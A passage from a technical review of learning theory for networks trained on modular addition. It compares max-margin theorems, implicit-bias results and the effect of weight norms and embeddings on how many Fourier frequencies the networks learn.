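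The networks in the first three rows use as many frequencies as the theorem predicts, although none of them satisfies all of its assumptions. Morwani and colleagues trained their ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty and it still learned all 35 frequencies, so a network can do this without the theorem's unusual norm. When they assigned each neuron to its strongest frequency, the neurons were spread almost evenly, with about 14 per frequency.

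The network of He and colleagues uses the same input weights for both numbers, which the theorem's optimal network cannot do. Its 512 neurons still covered all 11 frequencies, with an average of about 47 neurons per frequency, and their waves had nearly the same height. If the neurons are about equally large and are spread about evenly across the frequencies, each frequency gets about the same share of the total weight, as in the maximum-margin solution.

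These networks had many more neurons than frequencies, so random starting weights alone could explain why they agree with the theorem.

The transformer and the recurrent network saw only 30% of the pairs in their main runs, but missing data do not seem to explain the low frequency counts, at least for the recurrent network. When Rangamani increased the share to 70% in steps of 10 points, the recurrent network still used six to eight frequencies, and the ranks of its embedding, input and output matrices were always twice the number of frequencies.

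### Adding an embedding or a hidden layer

Most rows of the table differ in several respects at once, except in the comparison by McCracken and colleagues, who changed only the architecture and held the width, learning rate, weight decay and share of data used for training fixed. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, their networks learned about n/2 frequencies, or roughly 30 for moduli from 59 to 66, where n is the modulus and need not be prime. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to the order of log n (the natural logarithm of 66 is 4.2).

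The effect of the embedding is puzzling because the embedding does not let the network compute anything new. It gives each number a list of 128 values, and each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the two lists. Since 128 is larger than any of these moduli, a suitable embedding can reproduce every set of input weights that a one-hot network could have, including those of the all-frequency solution. However, the embedding changes the path that training takes and the weight norm needed to compute a given function, and either change could lead to fewer frequencies.

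A second hidden layer is a larger change because it allows new functions. McCracken and colleagues found that further layers reduced the number of frequencies slightly more, yet the deeper networks had lower losses and larger gaps between the right answer and the runner-up. They suggest that the later layers repeat the first layer's computation, which reinforces the right answer. So when networks differ in depth, the one with fewer frequencies does not necessarily have the smaller margin.

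They also measured how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus in networks without attention and in two kinds of small transformer, one with learned attention and one with fixed, uniform attention. The networks without attention covered moduli from 3 to 4,999. A logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well in all three cases. However, they varied the training settings with the modulus. For the networks without attention, the width was eight times the modulus, and the weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest. The count can therefore stay small over a very wide range of moduli, but these results do not isolate the effect of the modulus.

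In the largest set of runs, McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random starting points at the moduli 89 and 91. Each frequency turned up about 10,000 times, so which frequencies a network learns appears to depend on its starting point. Modulus 91 has 45 available frequencies, so the average is about 4.5 per network, which is also about the natural logarithm of 91.

### Why a logarithmic number can be enough

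McCracken and colleagues explain the small number of frequencies by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Several numbers between 0 and 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, even when the modulus is prime, a cluster of neurons with one frequency narrows the choice to the right answer and wrong answers that fit almost as well, and clusters with other frequencies rule out those wrong answers.

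Their Theorem 4.7 gives the exact threshold for random frequencies. It assumes that all m waves have height 1, so that the right answer scores m, and that each frequency f is an independent random draw in which all frequencies are equally likely. Choose a fraction δ and a probability ρ, both between 0 and 1. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, every wrong candidate scores more than δm below the right answer.

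With ρ = 1/2 and δ = π/e³ ≈ 0.156, the condition simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.73, so five frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a gap of more than 0.78. The transformer's five key frequencies have a larger gap, about 2.4.

The proof is partly heuristic. For a wrong candidate d places from the right answer, the gap is the sum of 1 − cos(2πfd/n) over the m frequencies f. This gap is small only if fd/n is close to a whole number for every frequency. McCracken and colleagues replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate for small x, and treat the frequencies as able to take any value. The chance of a small gap for a given d is then the volume of a small ball in m dimensions.

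In the example with five frequencies, this chance is about 0.16% for one distance and about 9% across all 56. Five random frequencies should therefore give the required gap about nine times out of ten. The theorem guarantees only a 50% chance because the last step of its proof uses a cruder approximation. In this example, each additional frequency shrinks the ball by a factor of roughly e, while a larger modulus adds distances at which the gap could be small, so the required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

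Trained networks only partly fit the assumptions. The runs at moduli 89 and 91 support the assumption that all frequencies are equally likely, but a network's frequencies are not drawn independently. At modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have also learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers that both of two related frequencies would support. The waves also differ in height. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the tallest of the five waves is about 1.6 times as high as the shortest.

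The close match between 4.5 frequencies and ln 91 also depends partly on the choice of δ. At modulus 91, the threshold would be 3.7 frequencies if the required gap were 0.1m, and 6.7 if it were 0.3m. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which values best describe real networks. The logarithmic growth is a firmer prediction than any particular number of frequencies.

The theorem cannot explain why an embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies. It shows that a logarithmic number is enough for a reasonable gap in any architecture. A one-hot network with one hidden layer could therefore also reach such a gap with five frequencies, but it learns about thirty. A reasonable gap is also not the same as a maximum margin, which requires every frequency in the squaring network. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the change occurs, and they leave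 open whether the training dynamics differ or the networks learn something that researchers have missed.

### Which networks to compare

Descriptions of the puzzle usually contrast the theorem's solution, which uses every frequency, with a trained transformer, which uses only a few. Rangamani, for example, observes that most theoretical work constructs networks with every frequency, while transformers and recurrent networks learn sparse solutions. The paper leaves open which factors in training produce the sparsity.

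But this contrast is between different architectures. The transformer adds an embedding and attention to the theorem's network, and the recurrent network adds an embedding and applies its hidden layer repeatedly. McCracken and colleagues attribute the small counts in earlier work to trainable embeddings. Their experiments support this for networks with one hidden layer, where adding an embedding alone reduces the count. The evidence is less direct for transformers, because attention could also contribute.

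Trained networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, the closest match to the theorem's network, use every frequency, as the maximum-margin solution does. Networks with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer use fewer. The embedding's effect is harder to explain, because the network could still represent the all-frequency solution, but training leads it to one with only a few frequencies.

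## What the theorems on implicit bias guarantee, and where they stop

The theorem of Morwani and colleagues identifies the weights with the largest normalized margin, but it doesn't cover training. Applying it to trained networks requires another result that connects training to margins. The existing results that guarantee a global maximum either don't address whether training finds it or assume networks unlike those in the modular-addition experiments. For ordinary training, the existing results guarantee only something weaker than a maximum.

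### The best weights under a vanishing penalty

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, studied the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty β‖θ‖^r, where β is the strength of the penalty, ‖θ‖ is any norm of the weights, and r is any positive power. Ordinary weight decay uses the L2 norm and r = 2. They showed that as β shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of the weights with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible value. This holds if the network is homogeneous, its output depends continuously on its weights, and some setting of the weights classifies every training point correctly.

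The reason is fairly simple. A network with norm R, normalized margin γ and homogeneity degree ν has a smallest gap of γR^ν, so its penalized loss is roughly

exp(−γR^ν) + βR^r.

When β is tiny, the best R is large, and the first term depends almost entirely on the product γR^ν. A network with a larger margin γ reaches the same loss with a smaller norm, so its penalty is smaller. In the squaring network, where ν = 3, doubling γ reduces the norm needed for the same loss by about 21%.

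Morwani and colleagues use this theorem to connect training to their maximum-margin solution. It suits their purpose because it allows any norm, including L2,3, and has a version for more than two classes. Wei and colleagues, who prove both versions, also show that weights with nearly the lowest penalized loss have nearly the maximum margin. The assumptions hold for the squaring network and for a ReLU network without biases, with or without a trainable embedding.

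The theorem describes the lowest point of the penalized loss, but gradient descent may stop somewhere else. The maximum margin also depends on the training data and the norm. For a network trained on 30% of the addition table, the theorem still holds, but the formula for γ* does not, because Morwani and colleagues derived it for the complete table.

### Where gradient flow ends up

Lyu and Li analysed training itself, using a loss with no penalty. They mainly studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Besides homogeneity and some mild regularity, they assume that the total loss over the training data at some moment falls below a threshold, which is ln 2 for cross-entropy. If a wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, and that data point alone contributes ln 2 or more. A total below ln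 2 therefore means that the network classifies every training point correctly. For the complete table at p = 71, this threshold requires an average loss below about 0.00014.

After that moment the total loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. The normalized margin can dip briefly, but a smoothed version of it never falls. If each data point contributes exp(−gap) to the loss, the smoothed version is

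−log(total loss) / ‖θ‖^ν.

The total loss over N data points lies between exp(−q) and N·exp(−q), where q is the smallest gap. The smoothed margin is therefore at most log(N)/‖θ‖^ν below the true margin, and this difference goes to zero as the weights grow.

A margin that keeps rising could still stop short of the maximum. To describe where it stops, Lyu and Li consider the margin problem in its minimum-norm form: find the weights with the smallest L2 norm for which every gap between the right answer and a wrong one is at least 1. They prove that whenever the direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖, approaches a limit, suitably scaled weights in that direction form a KKT point of this problem. In modular addition there is one gap for every pair (a, b) and every wrong candidate, and a KKT point meets three conditions:

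- Every gap is at least 1.
- The weight vector θ equals a sum of the gradients of the gaps, each multiplied by a number μ that is zero or positive, called its multiplier.
- The multiplier is zero for every gap larger than 1.

The gradient of a gap is the direction of change in the weights that increases the gap fastest. The second condition implies that, to first order, any small change in the weights that reduces the norm also reduces at least one of the gaps that are exactly 1, so no first-order improvement is available. This would guarantee a global optimum in a convex problem, but the margin problem for a network with a hidden layer is not convex. Lyu and Li point out that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a maximum, and that without further assumptions, convergence to a KKT point may be the best result one can hope for.

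They also leave open whether the direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖, converges, and they construct a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does converge for networks built from the usual components, such as linear, convolutional and ReLU layers without biases or skip connections. The path that θ/‖θ‖ traces has finite length, so it must converge to a point. For a modular-addition network, this means that each frequency's share of the weights tends to a fixed value. The proof covers tasks with two classes, and Ji and Telgarsky expect the same tools to handle cross-entropy with more than two.

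The squaring network's output is a smooth function of its weights, so Lyu and Li's theorem applies even to ordinary gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. ReLU is not smooth at zero, so for ReLU networks the theorem covers only gradient flow. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study other optimizers and also obtain KKT points, but for margin problems with other norms.

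Most experiments on modular addition use weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing forever, so these theorems do not cover those experiments. A similar condition still holds at any stationary point of the penalized loss. The pull of weight decay on θ there balances a sum of the gradients of the gaps, with each wrong answer's term multiplied by the probability that softmax gives that answer. If the decay is very weak and the gaps are large, nearly all of this probability belongs to the answers with the smallest gaps. The stationary point then comes close to meeting the KKT conditions, whether or not it is the global minimum of the penalized loss.

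### KKT points that are not optimal

A KKT point can be a poor solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give examples in which gradient flow converges to one that is not even a local optimum. The simplest has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and four weights:

output = s₁t₁x₁ + s₂t₂x₂.

Suppose there is one data point, x = (1, 2), whose output should be positive, and training starts from s₁ = t₁ = 1 and s₂ = t₂ = 0. The gradient for s₂ is proportional to t₂, and the gradient for t₂ is proportional to s₂, so both weights stay at zero and the second input goes unused, although it carries the stronger signal. The weights converge in direction to the solution that uses only the first input. Scaled to an output of 1, this solution has s₁ = t₁ = 1 and a squared norm of 2.

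Now let s₁ and t₁ be √(1 − ε) and let s₂ and t₂ be √(ε/2), for some small positive ε. The output is (1 − ε) + 2 · ε/2 = 1, as before, but the squared norm has dropped to 2 − ε. Better solutions therefore exist arbitrarily close to the limit of training. The best one uses only the second input and has a squared norm of 1. The KKT conditions don't rule out the limit of training because they only account for first-order effects of changing the weights. Here the second input's weights change in proportion to √ε, while the benefit is proportional to ε and is therefore second-order.

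The starting point in that example is chosen by hand, but Vardi and colleagues give another in which random starting weights can produce the failure. The network has two ReLU units, and two data points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), should both get a positive output. Suppose that at the start one unit is active on both points and has a positive output weight, while the other is inactive on both. The inactive unit never receives a gradient, so the active one must fit both points alone. It ends up pointing between the two inputs, at a large angle to each. Its squared norm is 8 for an output of 1, whereas two units that each fit one point would need less than half of that. If the directions of the random starting weights are uniform, this happens in about 0.6% of runs, counting the cases where either unit is the active one. With other data points, the solution can be worse than the best one by any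 factor.

Unused neurons explain only some of these failures. In a linear network with one hidden layer and no shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that a limit of gradient flow with no neuron at zero is a global optimum. For ReLU networks, and for networks with three or more layers, the same assumption does not guarantee even a local optimum. Their example for deeper networks is relevant to modular addition because its three-layer version has homogeneity degree 3, like the squaring network. Two inputs each pass through their own chain of three weights, the data point is (1, 1), and all the weights start at 1. By symmetry, training divides the output equally between the two chains. The squared norm for an output of 1 is then about 3.78, while a single chain would need only 3. The trained weights form a KKT point with both chains in use, but it is not a local optimum, because moving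 even a little of the output from one chain to the other reduces the norm.

### When training does reach the global maximum

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved the strongest result about training without a penalty. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, gradient flow reaches the global maximum margin under the following conditions:

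- The network has one hidden layer and homogeneity degree 2, and for every possible neuron there is another that computes its negative.
- The task has two classes, and the loss falls exponentially as the gap grows, as the logistic loss does.
- The output of a neuron is a smooth function of its weights, and the network can fit any labelling of the training inputs.
- The starting neurons cover every direction in the space of weights.
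- The distribution of the neurons' directions converges during training, and so does the relative importance of the data points in the gradient.

Chizat and Bach assume the last condition and leave its proof open.

Covering every direction ensures that no useful feature is missing at the start, which prevents the kind of failure Vardi and colleagues found. Chizat and Bach note that the starting point still matters in this setting. If all neurons begin with identical weights, they remain identical, and the limit is usually not the maximum-margin solution.

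Their proof also relies on a property specific to degree 2. The degree ν affects how fast small neurons grow compared with large ones. A neuron with norm r contributes to the scores in proportion to r^ν, so its gradient is proportional to r^(ν−1) and its relative growth rate to r^(ν−2). For ν = 2, this rate does not depend on r, so a tiny neuron that points in the best direction grows exponentially faster than larger neurons pointing elsewhere and eventually overtakes them. For ν = 3, a neuron half as large grows at half the relative rate, so a neuron with a useful direction can fall further behind one that started larger.

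The ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs has degree 2 and comes closest to meeting these conditions, but ReLU is not smooth, and modular addition has p classes. Chizat and Bach's partial result for ReLU, which they describe as a first step, requires inputs that vary continuously, whereas an addition table has p² separate pairs. It also requires a convergence assumption that they consider too strong. So the theorem is at most suggestive for the ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues that learned all 35 frequencies at p = 71. It does not apply to the squaring network, which has degree 3.

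Two related results don't change this. Wei and colleagues add a penalty and a little noise, which amounts to restarting a very small fraction of the neurons at every step. For infinitely wide, smooth networks of degree 2, they prove that training gets close to the lowest penalized loss in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and the size of the problem. Ji and Telgarsky prove a margin guarantee for finite networks with squared ReLU units and fixed output weights. If at some time every neuron is within a distance ε of its final direction, and every possible direction has a neuron within ε of it, the final margin is at most 4ε below the maximum for infinite width. The second condition is impractical for modular addition. At p = 71, the two one-hot inputs have 142 entries together, and covering all directions in 142 dimensions to within ε = 1/2 would take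 more than 10⁴⁰ neurons. Even with that many neurons, the bound would be uninformative, because 4ε = 2 is larger than any margin in their setting.

### Which modular-addition networks the theorems cover

The table compares the main types of network, all without biases. The network with an embedding has degree 3 because the embedding, hidden layer and output layer each contribute one power.

| Network | Degree | Largest margin at the lowest penalized loss | Training converges to a KKT point | Training reaches the maximum at infinite width |
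|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring units, one-hot inputs | 3 | Yes | Yes | No result |
| One hidden ReLU layer, one-hot inputs | 2 | Yes | For gradient flow | Close to the assumptions, but not proved |
| One hidden ReLU layer, trainable embedding | 3 | Yes | For gradient flow | No result |
| Two hidden ReLU layers, one-hot inputs | 3 | Yes | For gradient flow | No result |
| Transformer with softmax attention | – | No result | No result | No result |

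The networks that learned only a few frequencies are in the last three rows. No theorem shows that training reaches the maximum margin for any of them, and no one seems to have derived what their maximum-margin solutions look like. Their small number of frequencies therefore does not contradict any of the theorems.

The table has no results for the transformer because the transformer is not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the results of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky to nearly homogeneous networks, whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than the output can. An example is a ReLU layer followed by an output layer with a bias. Doubling all the parameters multiplies the contribution of the hidden units by four but the output bias by only two, so the bias matters less as the parameters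 grow.

For networks that are only nearly homogeneous, the loss must first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. After that, a modified normalized margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogenized network, which keeps only the terms of the highest degree. The main theorems cover two-class problems with the exponential loss.

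Cai and colleagues show that skip connections fit this definition, as do attention layers that use a linear function or a ReLU instead of softmax. Softmax attention does not fit because the softmax weights add up to 1 however large the parameters become. They therefore behave like a function of degree 0, while the definition requires a degree of at least 1. Normalization layers fail for the same reason. The result therefore does not cover the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, although Cai and colleagues believe that a broader definition could include these components.

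One of the transformers that McCracken and colleagues trained has fixed, uniform attention, so it has no softmax inside the network. If it also has no normalization layers, a multiclass version of the theorem's result on convergence in direction could apply. The homogenized network would lose the skip connection around the attention layer, however, because the path through that layer multiplies more weight matrices and so has a higher degree. Even if the extension applies, it guarantees only a KKT point.

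### A network with one frequency can meet the KKT conditions

In the squaring network, weights with a single frequency can meet the KKT conditions of the full margin problem, so convergence to a KKT point does not rule them out. The argument below is this reference's own. It assumes the L2 norm and all p² pairs as training data, a setting that Lyu and Li's theorem covers.

Take one frequency k and the group of six neurons described earlier, whose phases make all the unwanted terms cancel. All their waves have the same height h. Every other neuron in the network has zero weights. The score of candidate c is

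3h³ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For every pair, two wrong answers tie for second place, one on each side of the right answer. Each trails the right answer by 3h³(1 − cos(2π/p)). Setting this gap to 1 gives h ≈ 0.96 at p = 7. All other gaps are then larger than 1, and the first KKT condition holds.

We assign the same positive multiplier μ to both of these wrong answers for every pair, and zero to all other wrong answers, so the third condition also holds. The argument relies on the symmetry assumed here, which is that a multiplier may depend on the distance between the wrong answer and the right one, but not on the pair or on which side of the right answer the wrong one lies. We still have to check that the weights equal the sum of the gradients of the gaps, each times its multiplier.

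A neuron's contribution to any score is a product of three of its weights, so each term in the gradient is a product of two of them. If all the neuron's weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, and both sides of the stationarity condition are zero for any choice of multipliers.

**Absent frequencies in the active neurons.** Each active neuron must receive no gradient towards frequencies other than k. As in the earlier calculation of a neuron's average gap, the terms with u(a)² and v(b)² cancel over the complete table, because the multipliers are the same for every pair. What remains of the neuron's contribution to the weighted sum of gaps is a sum over frequencies,

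Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j) · m(j),

where m(j) is a number that depends on the multipliers and on j. Morwani and colleagues obtained the same kind of sum when they averaged over all wrong answers equally. Counting only the two nearest wrong answers changes m(j) but does not mix frequencies. The derivative with respect to û(j) is proportional to v̂(j)ŵ(−j), which is zero if v and w do not contain frequency j, and the same applies to the derivatives with respect to v̂(j) and ŵ(j). The constant parts of the weights, with j = 0, receive no gradient either, because m(0) = 0.

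**The frequency that is present.** Let U, V and W be the heights of a neuron's three waves. Its contribution to the weighted sum of gaps is

μp² · UVW · cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w) · (1 − cos(2π/p)),

and half its squared norm is (p/4)(U² + V² + W²). The phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, where the first cosine is at its maximum, so small changes of phase have no first-order effect. With U = V = W = h, the derivatives with respect to the heights agree if

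μ = 1 / (2ph(1 − cos(2π/p))).

This number is positive, about 0.20 at p = 7, and it is the same for all six neurons. All the KKT conditions hold.

The argument extends to any set of frequencies. Each frequency gets its own group of six neurons, and the groups have heights that minimize the total norm while keeping every gap at least 1. This smaller minimization problem has a multiplier for each distance. These multipliers pass the same three checks when spread evenly over all the pairs and both sides. Minimizing the norm may leave some of the chosen frequencies at zero, but no frequency outside the set can appear. If the groups for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies have equal heights, all wrong answers tie, equal multipliers work, and the network also meets the KKT conditions.

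The symmetry comes from these groups, which give every pair the same list of gaps. The network with the smallest norm among those restricted to the same frequencies might be a different one, and its gaps could vary from pair to pair. Its multipliers might then vary too, and the second check could fail.

At p = 113, networks with one frequency and networks with all 56 can both satisfy the KKT conditions. With six equal neurons per frequency, the single-frequency network's normalized L2 margin is only about 1.1% of the 56-frequency network's. Convergence to a KKT point therefore doesn't determine the number of frequencies or guarantee a margin near the maximum.

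Gradient flow can end at the single-frequency solution if training starts from the six neurons, with zeros everywhere else. Each answer's softmax probability then depends only on its distance from the right answer, which gives the gradient the symmetry that the argument needs. The six neurons grow at the same rate without changing direction, and the rest stay at zero. With a small amount of weight decay, the solution remains, but the six neurons stop growing at some size, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero for every weight in the network.

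An absent frequency plays the same role here as the unused input in the example of Vardi and colleagues. In their network, even a very small weight on the unused input saves more squared norm than it adds, because both amounts are quadratic in the weight. But in the squaring network, a new neuron with a small norm ε changes the gaps by an amount proportional to ε³ and adds ε² to the squared L2 norm, so a sufficiently small neuron adds more than it saves, however useful its frequency. Under the L2,3 norm, the amount added is cubic too. The single-frequency network still meets the first-order conditions there, but it is not a local optimum, because in the earlier comparison of shares at p = 7, the smallest gap rises as soon as a second frequency receives a small share.

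The argument has two main limits. It needs the complete addition table, because the second check fails in general when pairs are missing. Most of the networks with few frequencies were trained on only part of the table. The argument also assumes that the absent frequencies start at exactly zero. A random start contains some of every frequency, so training could approach such a solution only if a few frequencies outgrew all the others.

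## How the choice of norm changes the predicted number of frequencies

A network can meet the KKT conditions with one frequency or with all of them. The maximum-margin solution is more specific, but it depends on the norm used to measure the weights. Morwani and colleagues proved their theorem for the L2,3 norm, while ordinary weight decay penalizes the L2 norm. For some networks, switching from the L2,3 norm to the L2 norm changes the number of frequencies in the maximum-margin solution from all to a few.

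### Why the theorem uses the L2,3 norm

Replacing one neuron of norm 1 in the squaring network with eight copies of half the size leaves the network's output unchanged, because each copy contributes (1/2)³ = 1/8 as much to the scores. The L2,3 norm also stays the same, because the sum of the cubed norms is still 8 · 1/8 = 1. But the L2 penalty doubles, because the sum of the squared norms rises from 1 to 8 · 1/4 = 2.

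The L2,3 norm is one of the L2,b norms, each of which is the bth root of the sum of the bth powers of the neurons' L2 norms. In their proof, Morwani and colleagues bound the average gap by a constant times the sum of the νth powers of the neurons' norms, where ν is the homogeneity degree. If b equals ν, the norm fixes that sum, and any division of the weight among the best neurons gives the same average gap. If b is smaller than ν, the average gap is largest when a single neuron holds all the weight. If b is larger than ν, the gap is largest when all the neurons have the same norm.

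Ordinary weight decay on the squaring network has b = 2 and ν = 3, so it favors concentration. The proof fails in this case because it requires a network with both the largest possible average gap and the same gap on every pair. A single squaring neuron produces the same answer for every pair, since its square is never negative and its output weights are fixed. Morwani and colleagues remark that their analysis still gives the best neuron norms for other exponents, but that the neurons can't then be freely combined into a network with equal gaps. Their theorem therefore does not determine the L2 maximum-margin solution.

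### Five frequencies against all 56

We can still compare particular networks under the two norms. The comparison below is this reference's own calculation. It covers only squaring networks built from groups of single-frequency neurons whose unwanted terms cancel, so it can show that one network does better than another, but not which network is best overall.

Suppose a network uses K frequencies, with n neurons for each, and every neuron has norm r. Let g be the worst gap per unit of total wave height, which is the smallest value of G(δ) when the K frequencies have equal shares. The margin is then proportional to nKr³ · g. Dividing by the cube of the norm gives

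- under L2,3: nKr³ · g / (nKr³) = g
- under L2: nKr³ · g / (nKr²)^(3/2) = g/√(nK).

If both networks have the same number of neurons per frequency, n cancels in the comparison, and the L2 margin is proportional to g/√K.

| Modulus | Frequencies | K | L2,3 score: g | L2 score: g/√K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | Any one | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 113 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 0.482 | **0.216** |
| 113 | All | 56 | **1.009** | 0.135 |
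| 7 | Any one | 1 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 7 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.565 |
| 7 | All | 3 | **1.167** | **0.674** |

The five frequencies at p = 113 are those of Nanda and colleagues' transformer. As before, the worst wrong answer with these frequencies is 16 places from the right one. Under the L2,3 norm, the network with all 56 frequencies has about twice the margin of the network with five, but under the L2 norm, the network with five has 1.6 times the margin of the network with 56.

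At p = 7, using all three frequencies gives the largest margin under both norms. Going from one frequency to three triples the worst gap, while √K grows only by a factor of 1.73. At p = 113, going from five frequencies to 56 doubles the worst gap, but √K grows by a factor of 3.3.

The L2 norm does not favour the smallest possible number of frequencies either. At p = 113, any pair of frequencies leaves some wrong answer close to the right one on both circles. A classical bound on the spacing of points in a lattice limits the L2 score to 0.071 for any two frequencies and 0.205 for any three. Since g is at most 1.009, 22 or more equally weighted frequencies score at most 1.009/√22 = 0.2151, just below the 0.2156 of the transformer's five. To beat those five, a set of equally weighted frequencies must therefore have between four and 21 members. The L2 norm explains a preference for few frequencies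 over all of them, but it does not single out five.

Equal weights are a simplification. A wave of height a requires neurons with norms proportional to a^(1/3), so it contributes to the squared L2 norm in proportion to a^(2/3). Nanda and colleagues measured heights of roughly 44, 42, 45, 67 and 64 for their five waves, in order of frequency. With these heights instead of equal ones, the worst wrong answer is 22 places from the correct one rather than 16, the gap per unit of height rises to 0.506, and the L2 score rises from 0.216 to 0.228. At p = 7, the best unequal weighting of two frequencies scores 0.660 under L2, slightly below the 0.674 for all three.

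The assumption about the number of neurons matters more. If a network with five frequencies and a network with 56 both spread their weight evenly over the same 500 neurons, nK is 500 for both. Their L2 scores are then proportional to g, and the network with 56 frequencies has the better one. Having few frequencies is an advantage under L2 only if the weights of the surplus neurons shrink.

There is some evidence that they can. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes the growth of a group of weights as a drive from the loss minus a decay proportional to the group's squared norm. In its experiments on two-layer networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero while a few grew. For a squaring neuron of norm r, the drive is proportional to r³ and the decay to r², so below some size the decay exceeds the drive and the neuron shrinks.

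However, the transformer does not seem to keep its number of active neurons low. At least 433 of its 512 neurons are active, far more than the six per frequency that the squaring network needs. To explain the transformer's small number of frequencies, a norm would have to penalize additional frequencies without penalizing additional neurons.

### ReLU networks with one-hot inputs

In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the L2 penalty on a neuron is proportional to its contribution to the scores, after rescaling its weights to minimize the penalty. Such rescaling is possible because doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Half the neuron's squared norm is smallest when its input and output weights have equal L2 norms, and it then equals the product of those two norms. The neuron's contribution is proportional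 to the same product.

*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) expresses this as a representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which an architecture can compute a given function. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output, the paper cites earlier work showing that the cost reduces to the sum of the absolute output weights, with each neuron's input weights scaled to norm 1. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the output weight, does not change this sum.

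Here b = ν again, with both equal to 2. All frequencies also require the same norm, because relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other when the modulus is prime. If we ignore harmonics, the L2 margin is then proportional to g, as it was for the squaring network under L2,3, and the network with all 56 frequencies does better than the one with five, 1.009 to 0.482.

Results from trained networks match this prediction. With one-hot inputs, one hidden layer and an L2 penalty, the networks trained by Morwani and colleagues and by McCracken and colleagues learned about as many frequencies as were available. The success of the L2,3 theorem for these networks is not a coincidence, because the L2 norm has the same neutrality for a ReLU network of degree 2 that the L2,3 norm has for a squaring network.

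### What a trainable embedding does to the penalty

A trainable embedding changes how the L2 penalty treats frequencies. Each hidden unit's input weights on the numbers 0 to p − 1 come from the product of two trained matrices, the embedding and the hidden layer's weights. These matrices affect the network's output only through their product, but the L2 penalty applies to each matrix separately.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied this situation for any two matrices A and B that a network multiplies together. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along its independent directions, and their sum is the nuclear norm. For any factors,

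nuclear norm of ABᵀ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two sides are equal if AᵀA = BᵀB, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this balance holds at every stationary point of the penalized loss. The local minima with an L2 penalty on the factors are the same as those with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, given the largest rank that the factors allow. Under gradient flow, the difference between the two penalties also shrinks exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded, so the effect does not have to wait for the end of training.

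Factoring a matrix changes the effect of a penalty from only shrinking the singular values to also removing the small ones. In a small example, they fit a product ABᵀ to a 5-by-5 matrix with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At the stable solution, a penalty of strength λ subtracts λ from every singular value and removes those that would fall to zero or below. With λ = 0.4, the three largest remain, reduced to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The same penalty on a single unfactored matrix divides every singular value by 1 + λ, so all five remain.

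In modular addition, the directions are frequencies. The input waves of all the neurons with one frequency are mixtures of one cosine and one sine, so however many neurons there are, they add only two singular values to the product matrix. The cost of a frequency in this setting is again this reference's own calculation. Let F be the square root of the sum of the squared effective input weights of all the neurons with that frequency, and O the same quantity for their output weights. If the phases are spread evenly, the two singular values are equal, and their sum is √2 · F. The height a of the wave in the scores is proportional to F · O, and the smallest possible value of half the squared norm is

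- without an embedding: ½F² + ½O², which for a fixed height is lowest at F = O and is then proportional to a;
- with an embedding: √2 · F + ½O², which for a fixed height is lowest when F is proportional to a^(2/3), and the whole cost is then proportional to a^(2/3) too.

In the first case, two waves of height 1/2 incur the same penalty as one wave of height 1. In the second, they incur 2 · (1/2)^(2/3) = 1.26 times the penalty. Neither penalty depends on the number of neurons, because F and O are totals over all neurons. An embedding therefore penalizes additional frequencies but not additional neurons, which is the combination that the transformer seemed to require.

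The a^(2/3) scaling is the same as for the squaring network under L2, and a ReLU network with an embedding also has degree 3. The margin for K equal waves is again proportional to g/√K, and the table's values of 0.216 for the five frequencies and 0.135 for all 56 still apply.

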